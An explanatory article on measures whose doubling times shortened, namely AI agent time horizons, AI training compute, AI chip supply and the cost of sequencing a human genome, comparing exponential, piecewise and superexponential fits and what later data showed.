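# Technology metrics whose doubling times shrank, and what happened next

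## What a shrinking doubling time is, and why it matters for AI agents

A quantity's doubling time is how long it takes to become twice as large at its current growth rate. Engineers, economists and forecasters use it to describe technologies that improve by a roughly constant percentage each year. The best-known example is Moore's law, Intel cofounder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval, at first about every year and later about every two years. For some measures of technology, the doubling time has shrunk, so that each doubling took less time than the one before. The computing power used to train AI models, the cost of sequencing a human genome and the density of data on hard disks have all been through such a period.

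One measure of AI agents, the time horizon, now also has a shrinking doubling time. An agent is an AI model that can act on a computer over many steps. Its time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, publishes a chart of time horizons against release dates. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI researchers and Wall Street investors study the chart for signs that the boom is slowing or accelerating. The doublings have come faster since about 2024, and some forecasters expect the doubling time to keep shrinking. The nearest thing to a track record for that forecast is how earlier technologies progressed after they sped up.

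### From measurements to a doubling time

Two measurements are enough. Divide the later value by the earlier one, take the logarithm to base 2 to get the number of doublings between them, and divide the elapsed time by that number:

doubling time = elapsed time ÷ log₂(later value ÷ earlier value)

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded time horizons for several models. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, could complete tasks that take a programmer 4 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, could complete tasks that take a programmer 3 hours. The time horizon rose 45-fold, or 5.5 doublings, in 29 months, so it doubled every 5.3 months on average.

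Sources often give growth as a factor per year rather than a doubling time. The doubling time in months is then 12 divided by log₂ of that factor. A quantity that grows 2.5x a year doubles 1.32 times a year, or about once every 9 months. The same formula gives a halving time for falling costs. A price that drops each year to 40% of its previous level (1 ÷ 2.5) halves about every 9 months.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in ten years |
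|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4x | 32x |
| 12 months | 2x | about 1,000x |
| 9 months | 2.5x | about 10,000x |
| 7 months | 3.3x | about 145,000x |
| 4 months | 8x | about 1 billion x |

Detecting a change in the doubling time takes at least three measurements, and the result is much less certain than an estimate of the doubling time itself. OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, o1, came between GPT-4 and GPT-5, with a horizon of 40 minutes in December 2024. By Lee's figures, the doubling time was 6.3 months before o1 and 3.7 months after it, which looks like a strong acceleration. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours in February 2026, or two doublings in six months. But METR's confidence interval for that model runs from 5 hours to 66. A true value of 5 hours would mean that the last doubling time was 8 months and there was no acceleration, while 66 hours would mean a doubling time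 of about six weeks. Lee concludes that the apparent speed-up in those months may be real or a statistical artifact.

### Exponential, piecewise exponential, superexponential

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. It appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where each step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by the same amount. A shorter doubling time makes the line steeper.

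Piecewise exponential growth consists of two or more exponentials joined at break dates, each with its own constant doubling time. On a log scale, the chart has straight segments with a kink at each break. A kink usually suggests that a one-off change, such as a new method or a larger budget, raised the growth rate, which is no reason to expect another rise.

Superexponential growth has a doubling time that keeps shrinking, so its line bends upward on a logarithmic chart. In the simplest version, each doubling takes a fixed fraction less time than the last. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the study of dates behind the scenario *AI 2027*, used this version for time horizons. It started from a central estimate of 4.5 months per doubling and made each later doubling 10% shorter than the one before. The first four doublings then take 4.5, 4.05, 3.65 and 3.28 months. Ten doublings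 take about 29 months, compared with 45 under plain exponential growth.

The odd part is the total. If the first doubling takes T and each one is shorter by a fraction r, the time for infinitely many doublings is

T + T(1 − r) + T(1 − r)² + … = T ÷ r

With T at 4.5 months and r at 0.1, that comes to 45 months. By then, the plain exponential has doubled ten times and grown about a thousandfold, while the superexponential curve has gone to infinity. Most of the superexponential curve's doublings come near the end, with all those after the twentieth happening in less than six months.

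A second version is the hyperbola, y = C ÷ (t* − t), where t* is a fixed future date and C a constant. Take C = 100 and t* = 10 years. The quantity starts at 10, reaches 20 after 5 years, 40 after 7.5, 80 after 8.75, and grows past any limit as year 10 approaches. Halving the time left doubles the quantity, so each doubling takes half the time left before t*. (Someone who froze the growth rate at one instant would get 0.69 of the time left; the curve doubles sooner because it speeds up on the way.)

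In both versions, every doubling takes a constant share of the time left before the curve reaches infinity. The share is a tenth in Lifland and Jurkovic's curve, since 4.5 is a tenth of 45, and half in the hyperbola. The smaller the share, the longer the curve looks like an ordinary exponential. Growth whose formula reaches infinity at a finite date is called hyperbolic growth, whatever the share.

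Not all superexponential growth is hyperbolic, however. Suppose successive doublings take 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, with the nth doubling taking 12/n months. The doublings keep getting shorter, but their total time grows without limit, so the curve never reaches infinity. Whether a shrinking doubling time implies a date when the curve reaches infinity depends on how quickly the doublings shrink, which is harder to measure than whether they shrink.

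### Why a few points near a bend fit every curve

In an invented example, a quantity starts at 1 and reaches 2 in month 7, 4 in month 14, 8 in month 18 and 16 in month 22. Four different curves pass close to those five points.

| Curve | Values at months 0, 7, 14, 18, 22 | Value at month 34 |
|---|---|---|
| One exponential, doubling every 5.6 months | 0.9, 2.1, 5.0, 8.2, 13.4 | 59 |
| Piecewise exponential, 7 months then 4 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 128 |
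| First doubling 7.5 months, each 20% shorter | 1, 1.9, 4.3, 7.8, 16 | about 1,900 |
| Hyperbola with t* at month 24 | 1.4, 2.0, 3.5, 5.8, 17.3 | none: infinite at month 24 |

The piecewise curve fits perfectly because the numbers come from it, but none of the four curves misses any point by more than a factor of 1.5. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from less than half the central estimate to more than five times it. With errors that large, nobody could choose among the four curves. One year after the last measurement, the hyperbola no longer has a value, and the other three differ by a factor of more than 30.

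The curves agree near the bend because they have the same level and nearly the same slope there. They differ in curvature, which is very hard to estimate from a few noisy points. A longer history before the bend helps to rule out a single exponential, but it does little to distinguish a kink from a smooth upward curve. Telling those two apart takes several more doublings after the bend, even with formal statistical tests. Those doublings happened long ago for older technologies but are only now happening for AI agents.

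### How METR measures the time horizon

METR times skilled professionals on a set of mostly software tasks and runs each AI agent several times on the same tasks. It then fits a curve of the agent's chance of success against the logarithm of the human time, and the point where the curve crosses 50% is the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, who introduced the measure, write the curve as

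chance of success = σ(β · (log h − log t))

where t is the human time for the task, h the agent's horizon, β a number for how sharply success falls off with length, and σ the S-shaped logistic function, which equals one half at zero. A task exactly as long as the horizon (t = h) therefore has a 50% chance.

The tasks take people from 1 second to 30 hours. For example, picking out a shell script in a list of file names takes a person 3 seconds, and speeding up a financial backtesting program takes 8 hours. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Horizons are measured by how long the tasks take people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours. Requiring an 80% success rate made the horizons four to six times shorter.

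Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, possibly shorter since 2024, and AI Digest's *A new Moore's Law for AI agents*, updated in March 2026, puts it at four months for 2024–2025. The long-run growth rate is more certain than any one model's time horizon, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy or hard shifts all the models' horizons together. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human timings. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. The check did not cover the possibility that METR's human testers were stronger on the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong too. The newest models are also hard to measure with this method,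 and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, acknowledge that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### The superexponential reading

On the superexponential reading, the shorter doubling time since 2024 is the early part of a continuing decline rather than a one-time switch to a faster exponential. Its supporters offer arguments beyond the chart. Lifland and Jurkovic argue that for people, the jump from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the jump from one-day to two-day tasks, so later doublings may require less progress than earlier ones. They also note that this may not carry over to AI systems. AI Digest adds a feedback loop in which better agents help build still better agents.

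The first argument depends on whether equal multiples of task length are equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that they are not. Difficulty for the AI systems barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A horizon can therefore grow faster just because models have reached a range where difficulty rises slowly. But that range is at short task lengths, and elsewhere difficulty rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of human time. The results therefore don't support the idea that doublings are easier at long task lengths, though no one has tested tasks that take months.

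The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, makes a more abstract argument in *AI Futures Model* (2025), which updates its earlier forecasting model. If some future AI system outperforms people at tasks of every length, its horizon has no upper limit, so the trend "must shoot to infinity in finite time". A reader with a physics background objected on the group's blog that superexponential trends are "unphysical" and that an exponential is usually the right choice. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because an infinite horizon doesn't require an infinite amount of anything. It means only that no task is long enough to push the success rate down to 50%. But the argument doesn't show when growth would become faster than exponential, and horizons could grow exponentially for many years first.

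The forecasters were unsure whether the doubling time would shrink. Before counting any help from AI in AI research, Lifland gave a 45% probability to superexponential growth, 45% to exponential growth, and 10% to a doubling time that lengthens, while Jurkovic gave them 40%, 50%, and 10%.

One early version of the curve has already proved too high. In August 2025, when GPT-5 had just scored an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a forum commenter, tdko, read the superexponential line on an *AI 2027* graph as predicting 4 hours by the end of that year. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon that December was 27 minutes, about a ninth of the forecast, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. But the same model set a record of 4 hours 49 minutes at the 50% level. The miss is evidence against that particular curve, with its starting point and the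 rate at which its doubling time shrinks, more than against superexponential growth in general.

Older technologies allow a cleaner test because their doubling times shortened years or decades ago. We can check whether the doubling time then kept shrinking, returned to its old length or a longer one, or held steady at the new, shorter length.

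## Computing power used to train AI models, from 2010

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train an AI model. It doubled roughly every 20 months until about 2010, and has doubled about every six months since then. For a few years in the 2010s, training compute for the largest models seemed to be growing much faster. Training compute is the closest precedent for the time horizon because it is one of the main inputs to the same AI models. Researchers have also measured it repeatedly, and one group directly tested whether its growth was hyperbolic.

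### Before and after 2010

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues collected estimates of the computing power used to train 123 notable AI systems from 1952 to 2022. For the 19 systems before 2010, it doubled every 21 months (95% confidence interval: 17 to 29). That is close to Moore's law, which suggests that researchers mostly relied on improvements in computers and that their budgets hardly grew.

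Around 2010, AI researchers turned to deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. They had found that these networks trained well on graphics processors (GPUs) and that larger networks often gave better results. Training compute began growing much faster, though there was no sudden jump at the changeover. The growth rate is almost the same whether the new period starts in 2010 or 2012.

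The best-known estimate of the new slope comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. For most systems, they counted the arithmetic operations that training required. Where a paper gave too little detail for that, they estimated the total from the number of chips and the training time. They checked some systems both ways, including AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet image-recognition competition in 2012. It trained for five to six days on two GPUs, each capable of 1.58 trillion operations per second. Assuming that the training used a third of that speed, the total is

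2 × (1.58 × 10¹²) × (5.5 × 86,400 seconds) × 0.33 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Counting the operations in the network gives nearly the same answer. Amodei and Hernandez aimed to estimate each system's training compute to within a factor of 2 or 3, which is accurate enough when the systems differ by a factor of thousands.

"AI and Compute", a 2018 OpenAI analysis, estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that DeepMind published in October 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. At the pace of Moore's law, it would have grown sevenfold. But the trend line was based on only 15 systems, by Sevilla and colleagues' count, and AlphaGo Zero was the last of them.

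OpenAI attributed some of the growth to better chips and most of it to researchers paying to use more chips at once. From 2012 to 2014, most of the systems on its list trained on 1 to 8 GPUs. From 2014 to 2016, the large ones used 10 to 100. After that, new training methods let researchers spread some kinds of work over many more chips.

Amodei and Hernandez wrote that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term", and thought it could continue for several more years. The largest runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware, so they thought that absolute limits were far away. The limits were closer than this comparison suggests, because the trend was roughly a tenfold increase each year, and at that rate $5 million becomes $1 trillion in a little over five years. Cheaper chips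 would add only about another year. Two months later, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the rate of growth "astoundingly fast" and examined what would follow if it continued.

### Six months for most systems, ten for the largest

In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's list and found that growth had stalled. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model and the largest system of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier. That implied a doubling time of more than two years, compared with the 3.4 months estimated in OpenAI's post less than three years before.

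Sevilla and colleagues resolved much of the disagreement by using about three times as many systems as any earlier collection. They split the systems after 2010 into two groups. For 72 systems of ordinary size, compute doubled every 5.7 months, with an interval of 4.3 to 9.0. For 16 much larger systems, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, compute began roughly a hundred times higher and doubled every 9.9 months, with an interval of 7.7 to 17.1.

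OpenAI's figure was about right for the years it covered. For all the systems in the larger dataset taken together, training compute doubled every 3.7 months between AlexNet and the end of 2017, and every 4.5 months from then until February 2022. The doubling time for the whole period from 2012 to 2022 is 5.7 months, longer than in either part, because the line fitted to the earlier years ends near 10²¹ FLOP and the line fitted to the later years starts about twenty times lower, near 5 × 10¹⁹. A few game-playing systems that used enormous amounts of compute had raised the end of the earlier line. Growth measured over five or six years can therefore look very fast just because of which systems fall near the end.

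Either a single trend slowed down after 2017, or a handful of companies started spending far more than everyone else in late 2015 and formed a separate trend. Sevilla and colleagues preferred the second reading, because the largest projects seem to have had a different kind of budget. Rough outside estimates put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $35 million and that of GPT-3 at $4.6 million. But Sevilla's team chose the large systems by eye before setting a statistical threshold, and they were not confident in the distinction. With so few large systems, the ten-month doubling time could also be noise. If it was real, they suggested, the causes might include the chip shortage of 2020–22, the difficulty of building large clusters, budget limits, and companies keeping their biggest models secret.

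Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the paper, concluded that many forecasts based on OpenAI's doubling time had been too fast by about a factor of two. Over ten years, doubling every 3.4 months multiplies compute by about 40 billion, while doubling every six months multiplies it by about a million.

### Did the frontier keep accelerating?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, repeated the analysis in 2024 with 333 compute estimates since 2010, up from 98. It also redefined a frontier model as one that was among the ten largest ever trained when it came out. The earlier paper had counted systems that were well above the average of their time, so its result depended on how many small models were in the dataset.

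By this definition, frontier compute grew 5.3x a year between 2010 and May 2024 (90% interval 4.9x to 5.7x), doubling every five months. Using a top 5 or a top 20 instead hardly changes the rate, but the old definition lowers it to 3.7x a year on the same data, a doubling every 6.4 months. For all notable models, large and small, the rate was 4.1x a year.

Epoch then tested whether the rate had changed. It fitted four curves to the frontier models: a single exponential, two exponentials joined at a kink, two exponentials with a jump between them, and a hyperbola. It compared them using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra parameter. Lower is better, and statisticians usually treat a gap of 10 as very strong evidence for the lower-scoring curve. Epoch ran the comparison with and without two versions of DeepMind's Go program,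 AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

| Curve | BIC without the two AlphaGo systems | Latest growth per year | BIC with them | Latest growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One exponential | 222.4 | 5.3x | 239.3 | 5.3x |
| Two exponentials, kink | 201.5 | 4.2x | 201.4 | 3.3x |
| Two exponentials, jump | 203.2 | 4.8x | 195.1 | 4.4x |
| Hyperbola | 261.6 | n/a | 276.1 | n/a |

The scores are comparable only within a column, since the two columns use different data. In both columns, a slowdown in growth fits much better than a single exponential. Without the AlphaGo systems, growth slows at the start of 2018 in the best fit, though the change could lie anywhere from October 2016 to August 2019. After the change, frontier compute grew 4.2x a year, doubling every 5.8 months.

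Including the AlphaGo systems makes the slowdown look sharper, with growth afterwards of only 3.3x a year, or a doubling every seven months. Both systems date from 2017, just before the kink, and were far larger than most other models of their time. They raise the point where the two trend lines meet, which makes the first line steeper and the second flatter. Epoch preferred to leave them out because, unusually, most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data. Leaving them out is a judgement call, and Epoch said that it was not confident in the exact rates or the date of the slowdown. An earlier analysis by Andrew Lohn, in 2023, also found a slowdown after about 2017, using Epoch's data and a different definition of the frontier.

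The hyperbola came last in both columns, about 37 to 39 points behind a plain exponential. When Epoch resampled the data 1,000 times, the hyperbola beat the plain exponential in 0% of the samples. It was also worse at predicting models left out of the fit. One would expect these results if growth slowed, because a hyperbola's growth rate can only rise. The evidence for the slowdown itself is weaker on the prediction test. Without the AlphaGo systems, the kinked line predicted the left-out models only slightly better than a single straight line.

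For the whole set of notable models, Epoch could not rule out an acceleration, because the hyperbola scored only 2.7 points worse than the exponential and beat it in 24% of the samples. The tests also start in 2010, after the largest change of slope. Growth since the 1950s clearly did speed up, and Epoch left open the possibility that it had been accelerating smoothly over the very long run.

For frontier models, though, the acceleration ended. Training compute doubled about 34 times between 2010 and May 2024, and the doubling time was, if anything, slightly longer at the end than at the beginning. By comparison, the time horizons of AI agents have doubled fewer than ten times since 2024.

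### Catch-up growth

Epoch tentatively attributes the fast growth before 2018 to a "compute overhang". In 2010, AI experiments used far less computing power than existing computers could provide. When developers saw that deep learning improved with scale, they could buy more GPUs off the shelf and link them together, so compute grew much faster than chips improved. Runs beyond roughly 10²² FLOP needed large, purpose-built clusters and better hardware, both of which take time to develop, and growth slowed.

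OpenAI's figures from 2018 fit this account fairly well. Going from a few GPUs in 2012 to a hundred in 2016 took money and some engineering, but the GPUs were ordinary products. The biggest run on OpenAI's list before 2017, for Google's translation system, used about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, just under the level where Epoch thinks the easy growth ended. AlphaGo Zero used about 15 times that level, and no language model surpassed it for almost three years. Still, Epoch said it lacked the information to establish the cause. The chip shortage and the cost of very large runs could also have slowed growth.

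Language models are a clearer case because the level they were catching up with is visible. In 2017 they were much smaller than the largest AI systems of other kinds, and they caught up around the time of GPT-3. Between June 2017 and May 2024, the compute used for notable language models grew 9.5x a year, doubling every 3.7 months, which is almost as fast as OpenAI's estimate for the earlier period.

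For the ten largest language models at each date, Epoch found a kink in the growth of training compute in mid-2020, with an interval from April 2019 to December 2021. A curve with a kink beat a plain exponential in 98% of the random samples, and a hyperbola did so in 0%. After the kink, compute grew 5.0x a year, with an interval from 3.1x to 7.3x, similar to the frontier as a whole. A curve that also has a jump gives 6.7x a year. All of these rates are below the 10x a year that a single exponential gives for the same models.

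When a field is catching up, its growth rate depends on how far behind it is and how quickly people decide to spend money on it. Neither factor predicts how fast the field will grow once it has caught up. In 2019, a chart of language models alone would have shown training compute doubling in under four months, with no sign that this pace would end. Readers could have found that warning in a chart of the size and growth rate of the largest AI systems of any kind.

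### Extending the 3.4-month trend to 2025

Someone could have extended OpenAI's trend from AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 to July 2025. AlphaGo Zero used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, or 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

- Time elapsed: 93 months
- Doublings: 93 ÷ 3.4 = 27.4
- Growth: 2²⁷·⁴ ≈ 170 million
- Predicted largest run: 1.5 × 10²³ × 170 million ≈ 2.6 × 10³¹ FLOP

The largest known training run at that date was for xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that it used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 50,000 times less than predicted. A threefold error in the starting point would make little difference.

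The predicted run was never affordable. Even if AlphaGo Zero had needed only $1 million of hardware, 170 million times as much compute would have cost $170 trillion at 2018 prices. Epoch estimates that the compute available per dollar improves by about 1.35x a year, which would lower the cost to about $17 trillion for a run of the same length.

Training compute grew about 3,300-fold between AlphaGo Zero and Grok 4, an average doubling time of eight months. That figure is misleading because AlphaGo Zero is an unusual starting point. From GPT-3 in May 2020 to Grok 4, compute doubled every 5.8 months, which matches Epoch's estimate for frontier models since 2018.

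A forecast that assumed the acceleration had ended for good would also have been wrong. Lyzhov's estimate implied a doubling time of at least two years. Starting from GPT-3, doubling every two years gives about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by July 2025, which is nearly 300 times too low. Growth stalled between 2017 and 2020 mostly because the rest of the field was catching up with one outlier.

A forecaster with more data could have done much better. In June 2020, the growth rate since 2010 was 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. Starting from GPT-3, those rates give about 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest training run in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵. The 3.4-month doubling would have given 3 × 10²⁶, 15 times that estimate.

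### Longer runs, more chips, faster chips

According to Epoch AI's figures, updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. The 90% interval is 4x to 6x a year, which overlaps with the range for all frontier models since 2018, so there is no clear sign that growth has sped up or slowed since then.

The recent estimates are less reliable than the older ones because AI companies now say little about how they train their models. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP but labels the figure speculative, because it rests largely on comparisons with other models. A change in the growth rate during 2025 or 2026 would therefore be hard to detect.

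Epoch AI separated the three sources of growth since 2018 by fitting a trend to each. Because the growth rates multiply, each source's share of the total growth is proportional to the logarithm of its rate.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| More chips per run | 1.69x | about 40% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53x | about 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41x | about 27% |

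Only the improvement in chip performance resembles Moore's law. On its own, it would increase training compute by 1.41x a year, doubling it every two years, which is close to the rate in the decades before 2010. The rest of the growth comes from developers buying more chips and running them for longer, both of which have limits.

Training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, but it is close to a limit. Chips and training methods keep improving, so if a run is too long, a developer could get a better model by starting later. Epoch AI estimates that this rules out runs longer than about nine months, and that frontier models will reach that length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If training time then stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute would grow 3.6x a year instead of 5x, and its doubling time would rise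 from 5.2 months to 6.5. Developers could make up for the slowdown by adding chips more quickly, if they can get them.

### The supply of AI chips

Growth in the supply of chips has also sped up and then slowed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many AI chips the main designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) deliver each quarter, based on company reports, analysts and the press. It converts the totals into equivalents of the H100, Nvidia's most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, by comparing how many 8-bit operations each chip can perform per second. Most estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 either way.

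In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly 6x, doubling every 4.6 months. Epoch AI links the surge to demand for AI after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and to the arrival of the H100.

The dataset covers more companies in later years, which could distort the growth rate, but Nvidia's sales alone show the same surge. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2022 had the capacity of about 77,000 H100s. Those it sold in the last quarter of 2023 had the capacity of about 450,000, or 5.8 times as much. The H100 accounts for the entire increase. Its sales rose from about 32,000 to 422,000, while sales of its predecessor, the A100, fell by 87%. A single product entering mass production can raise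 the growth rate sharply for a year, but repeating that the next year requires another product like it.

In late 2023, the chip data showed a doubling time of less than five months, but that time nearly doubled afterwards. An earlier Epoch summary gave a single growth rate of 3.3x a year for total capacity since 2022, so it did not show the change. Growth may have slowed further in the latest data, but the slowdown is not statistically significant. It may also reflect a pause between chip generations, because Nvidia had only just begun shipping its next one, Rubin.

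The largest training runs have been growing faster than the supply of chips. Excluding growth from longer training times, the computing power behind these runs has grown about 3.6x a year. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and it will grow more slowly than that if new capacity keeps growing at 2.5x a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* points out that the largest runs can outgrow the total stock only by taking up a larger share of it, which cannot continue forever.

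AI companies still have room to increase their computing power faster than the world total for a few years. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the share of the world's AI compute used by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in 2025 at only 20–30%. OpenAI's computing power was growing about 4x a year, while the world's was growing 3x. If all three companies kept growing at OpenAI's rate and the world at 3x, they would use all of the world's AI compute in four to six years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the chip supply.

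## The cost of sequencing a human genome, from 2001

The cost of sequencing a human genome fell mainly because laboratories switched to a new kind of machine, whereas training compute grew mainly because AI developers used more chips and ran them for longer. Sequencing means working out the order of the chemical letters, or bases, in an organism's DNA, and a human genome has about 3 billion of them. The cost halved about every 20 months until late 2007, then every 5 months for four years. From late 2011 to 2022 it halved only about every 33 months, slower than before the speed-up.

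The best record comes from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which tracked costs at the sequencing centres it funded. Its chart is famous among geneticists. Complete Genomics, a maker of sequencing machines, claims in *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* (2024) that no other chart has appeared on more of the industry's slides.

### What NHGRI counted

The centres reported what they spent on labour, chemicals, overheads, initial data processing and machines, with the price of each machine spread over three years. They left out quality control, the development of new methods, and most of the analysis, including assembling the data into a genome. NHGRI's figures therefore measure the cost of producing data at a few large, publicly funded centres. A customer might pay more or less, and a hospital that wants a diagnosis has to pay for much more than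 the data.

The cost per genome is also a calculation rather than a bill. For much of the period the centres were sequencing other things, such as the chicken, the chimpanzee, the honeybee and the sea urchin. Human projects made up most of their output only from 2009, according to Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, a history of the chart that Kris Wetterstrand of NHGRI co-wrote. NHGRI took the average cost of a megabase (a million bases) of raw data, whatever the organism, and scaled it up:

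cost per genome = cost per megabase × 3,000 × coverage

Coverage is the average number of times the machines read each base. They must read it several times because single readings contain errors and the pieces need to overlap. NHGRI assumed 6-fold coverage for the older machines and 30-fold for most of the newer ones, which read shorter pieces. In October 2007, a megabase cost $397.09, so a genome cost $397.09 × 3,000 × 6, or about $7.15 million.

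Popular accounts often start from the $2.7 billion cost of the Human Genome Project, which finished the first human sequence in 2003. That sum also paid for mapping, new technology, the genomes of other organisms and research on ethics. In a separate fact sheet, NHGRI puts the cost of the first sequence itself between $500 million and $1 billion, and estimates that a second one would have cost about $50 million in 2003. A chart that starts at $2.7 billion instead of NHGRI's first entry, $95.3 million in September 2001, shows almost five extra halvings only because it defines the cost differently.

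### Four halving times

For the four years of fastest decline, the arithmetic is:

- Cost in October 2007: $7,147,571
- Cost in October 2011: $7,743
- Ratio: 7,147,571 ÷ 7,743 ≈ 923
- Halvings: log₂ 923 ≈ 9.85
- Halving time: 48 months ÷ 9.85 ≈ 4.9 months

The same calculation for the other stretches gives the following.

| Stretch | Cost per genome | Months | Halvings | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
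| Sept 2001 to Oct 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.15 million | 73 | 3.7 | 20 months |
| Oct 2007 to Oct 2011 | $7.15 million to $7,743 | 48 | 9.85 | 4.9 months |
| Oct 2011 to Apr 2015 | $7,743 to $4,211 | 42 | 0.9 | 48 months |
| July 2015 to May 2022 | $1,363 to $525 | 82 | 1.4 | 60 months |
| Whole period | $95.3 million to $525 | 248 | 17.5 | 14 months |

The last value, for May 2022, needs a correction. Wetterstrand and LoTempio's table gives $562, but its per-genome column seems to be shifted by three rows after 2015 and no longer matches the cost per megabase. That month's cost per megabase, $0.006, implies about $540 per genome. HolonIQ's *Average cost of sequencing a human genome, 2001-2022 (USD Millions)* (2023), which reproduces NHGRI's data, gives $525. Using $562 instead of $525 would lengthen the last halving time from 60 months to 64.

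A bigger problem is that the centres had almost stopped sequencing by then. They produced about 1.6 billion megabases in the quarter to February 2020 but only 2 million in each of the last two quarters, enough for about 23 human genomes. The cost per megabase had already reached $0.006 in November 2020. Ending the series there would give a halving time of just under four years rather than five.

The halving times also depend on the choice of break dates. The cost fell by two-thirds between April and July 2015, but the table omits this drop because it falls between two of the periods shown. With the drop included, the cost halved every 18 months from October 2011 to October 2015, about as fast as in the early 2000s. The plateau was real, but the slowdown after 2011 looks less severe when the 2015 drop is included. From October 2011 to May 2022, the halving time was 33 months.

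The halving time shrank once, very suddenly, and the cost fell fastest in the first year afterward. No choice of dates gives a halving time that kept shrinking.

| Year to October | Fall in cost | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 21x | 2.7 months |
| 2009 | 4.9x | 5.3 months |
| 2010 | 2.4x | 9.4 months |
| 2011 | 3.8x | 6.3 months |
| 2012 | 1.2x | 53 months |

By October 2008, the halving time for the cost of sequencing a human genome had fallen from 20 months to under three. The chart would have looked like the start of a superexponential decline at that point, but the halving time had doubled a year later.

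NHGRI's charts include a Moore's law line for comparison, which shows costs halving every two years. Sequencing costs fell slightly faster than that line before 2008 and more slowly after 2011. Over the two decades they still fell far more than the line, because they halved every five months during the four years in between.

### One fragment per tube, or millions on a slide

All of NHGRI's figures up to October 2007 come from Sanger sequencing, the method behind the Human Genome Project. A laboratory copies one fragment of DNA many times, mixing in some altered bases that stop the copying wherever they are added. This produces copies of every possible length, each carrying a dye whose colour identifies its last base. A machine draws the copies through a thin tube, where the short ones travel faster, and a detector records the colours in order.

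Each tube yielded 500 to 600 bases from one fragment per run. At 6-fold coverage, a human genome needed 18 billion bases of data, or about 33 million successful readings. A typical machine had 96 tubes, so this took about 340,000 runs. The centres automated the preparation and used less of the expensive chemicals, but each fragment still needed its own reaction and its own tube.

Next-generation machines removed that limit. The version that came to dominate, developed by Solexa, fixes millions of fragments to a glass slide and copies each one in place to form a small cluster. It then adds a single dyed base to every cluster at once, photographs the slide, removes the dye and repeats. After 100 rounds it has read 100 bases from every cluster. The chemicals and photographs cost about the same however many clusters are on the slide, so packing in more of them makes each base cheaper to read.

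Covering a genome thirty-fold with 100-base readings takes 900 million readings, about 27 times as many as Sanger sequencing needs. Readings this short are also hard to fit together without an existing human genome as a guide, so the cheap genomes of the 2010s depended on the expensive one of 2003. NHGRI's cost per genome allows for the extra coverage, so it fell only about fivefold between October 2007 and April 2008, while the cost of raw data fell 26-fold, from $397 to $15 a megabase.

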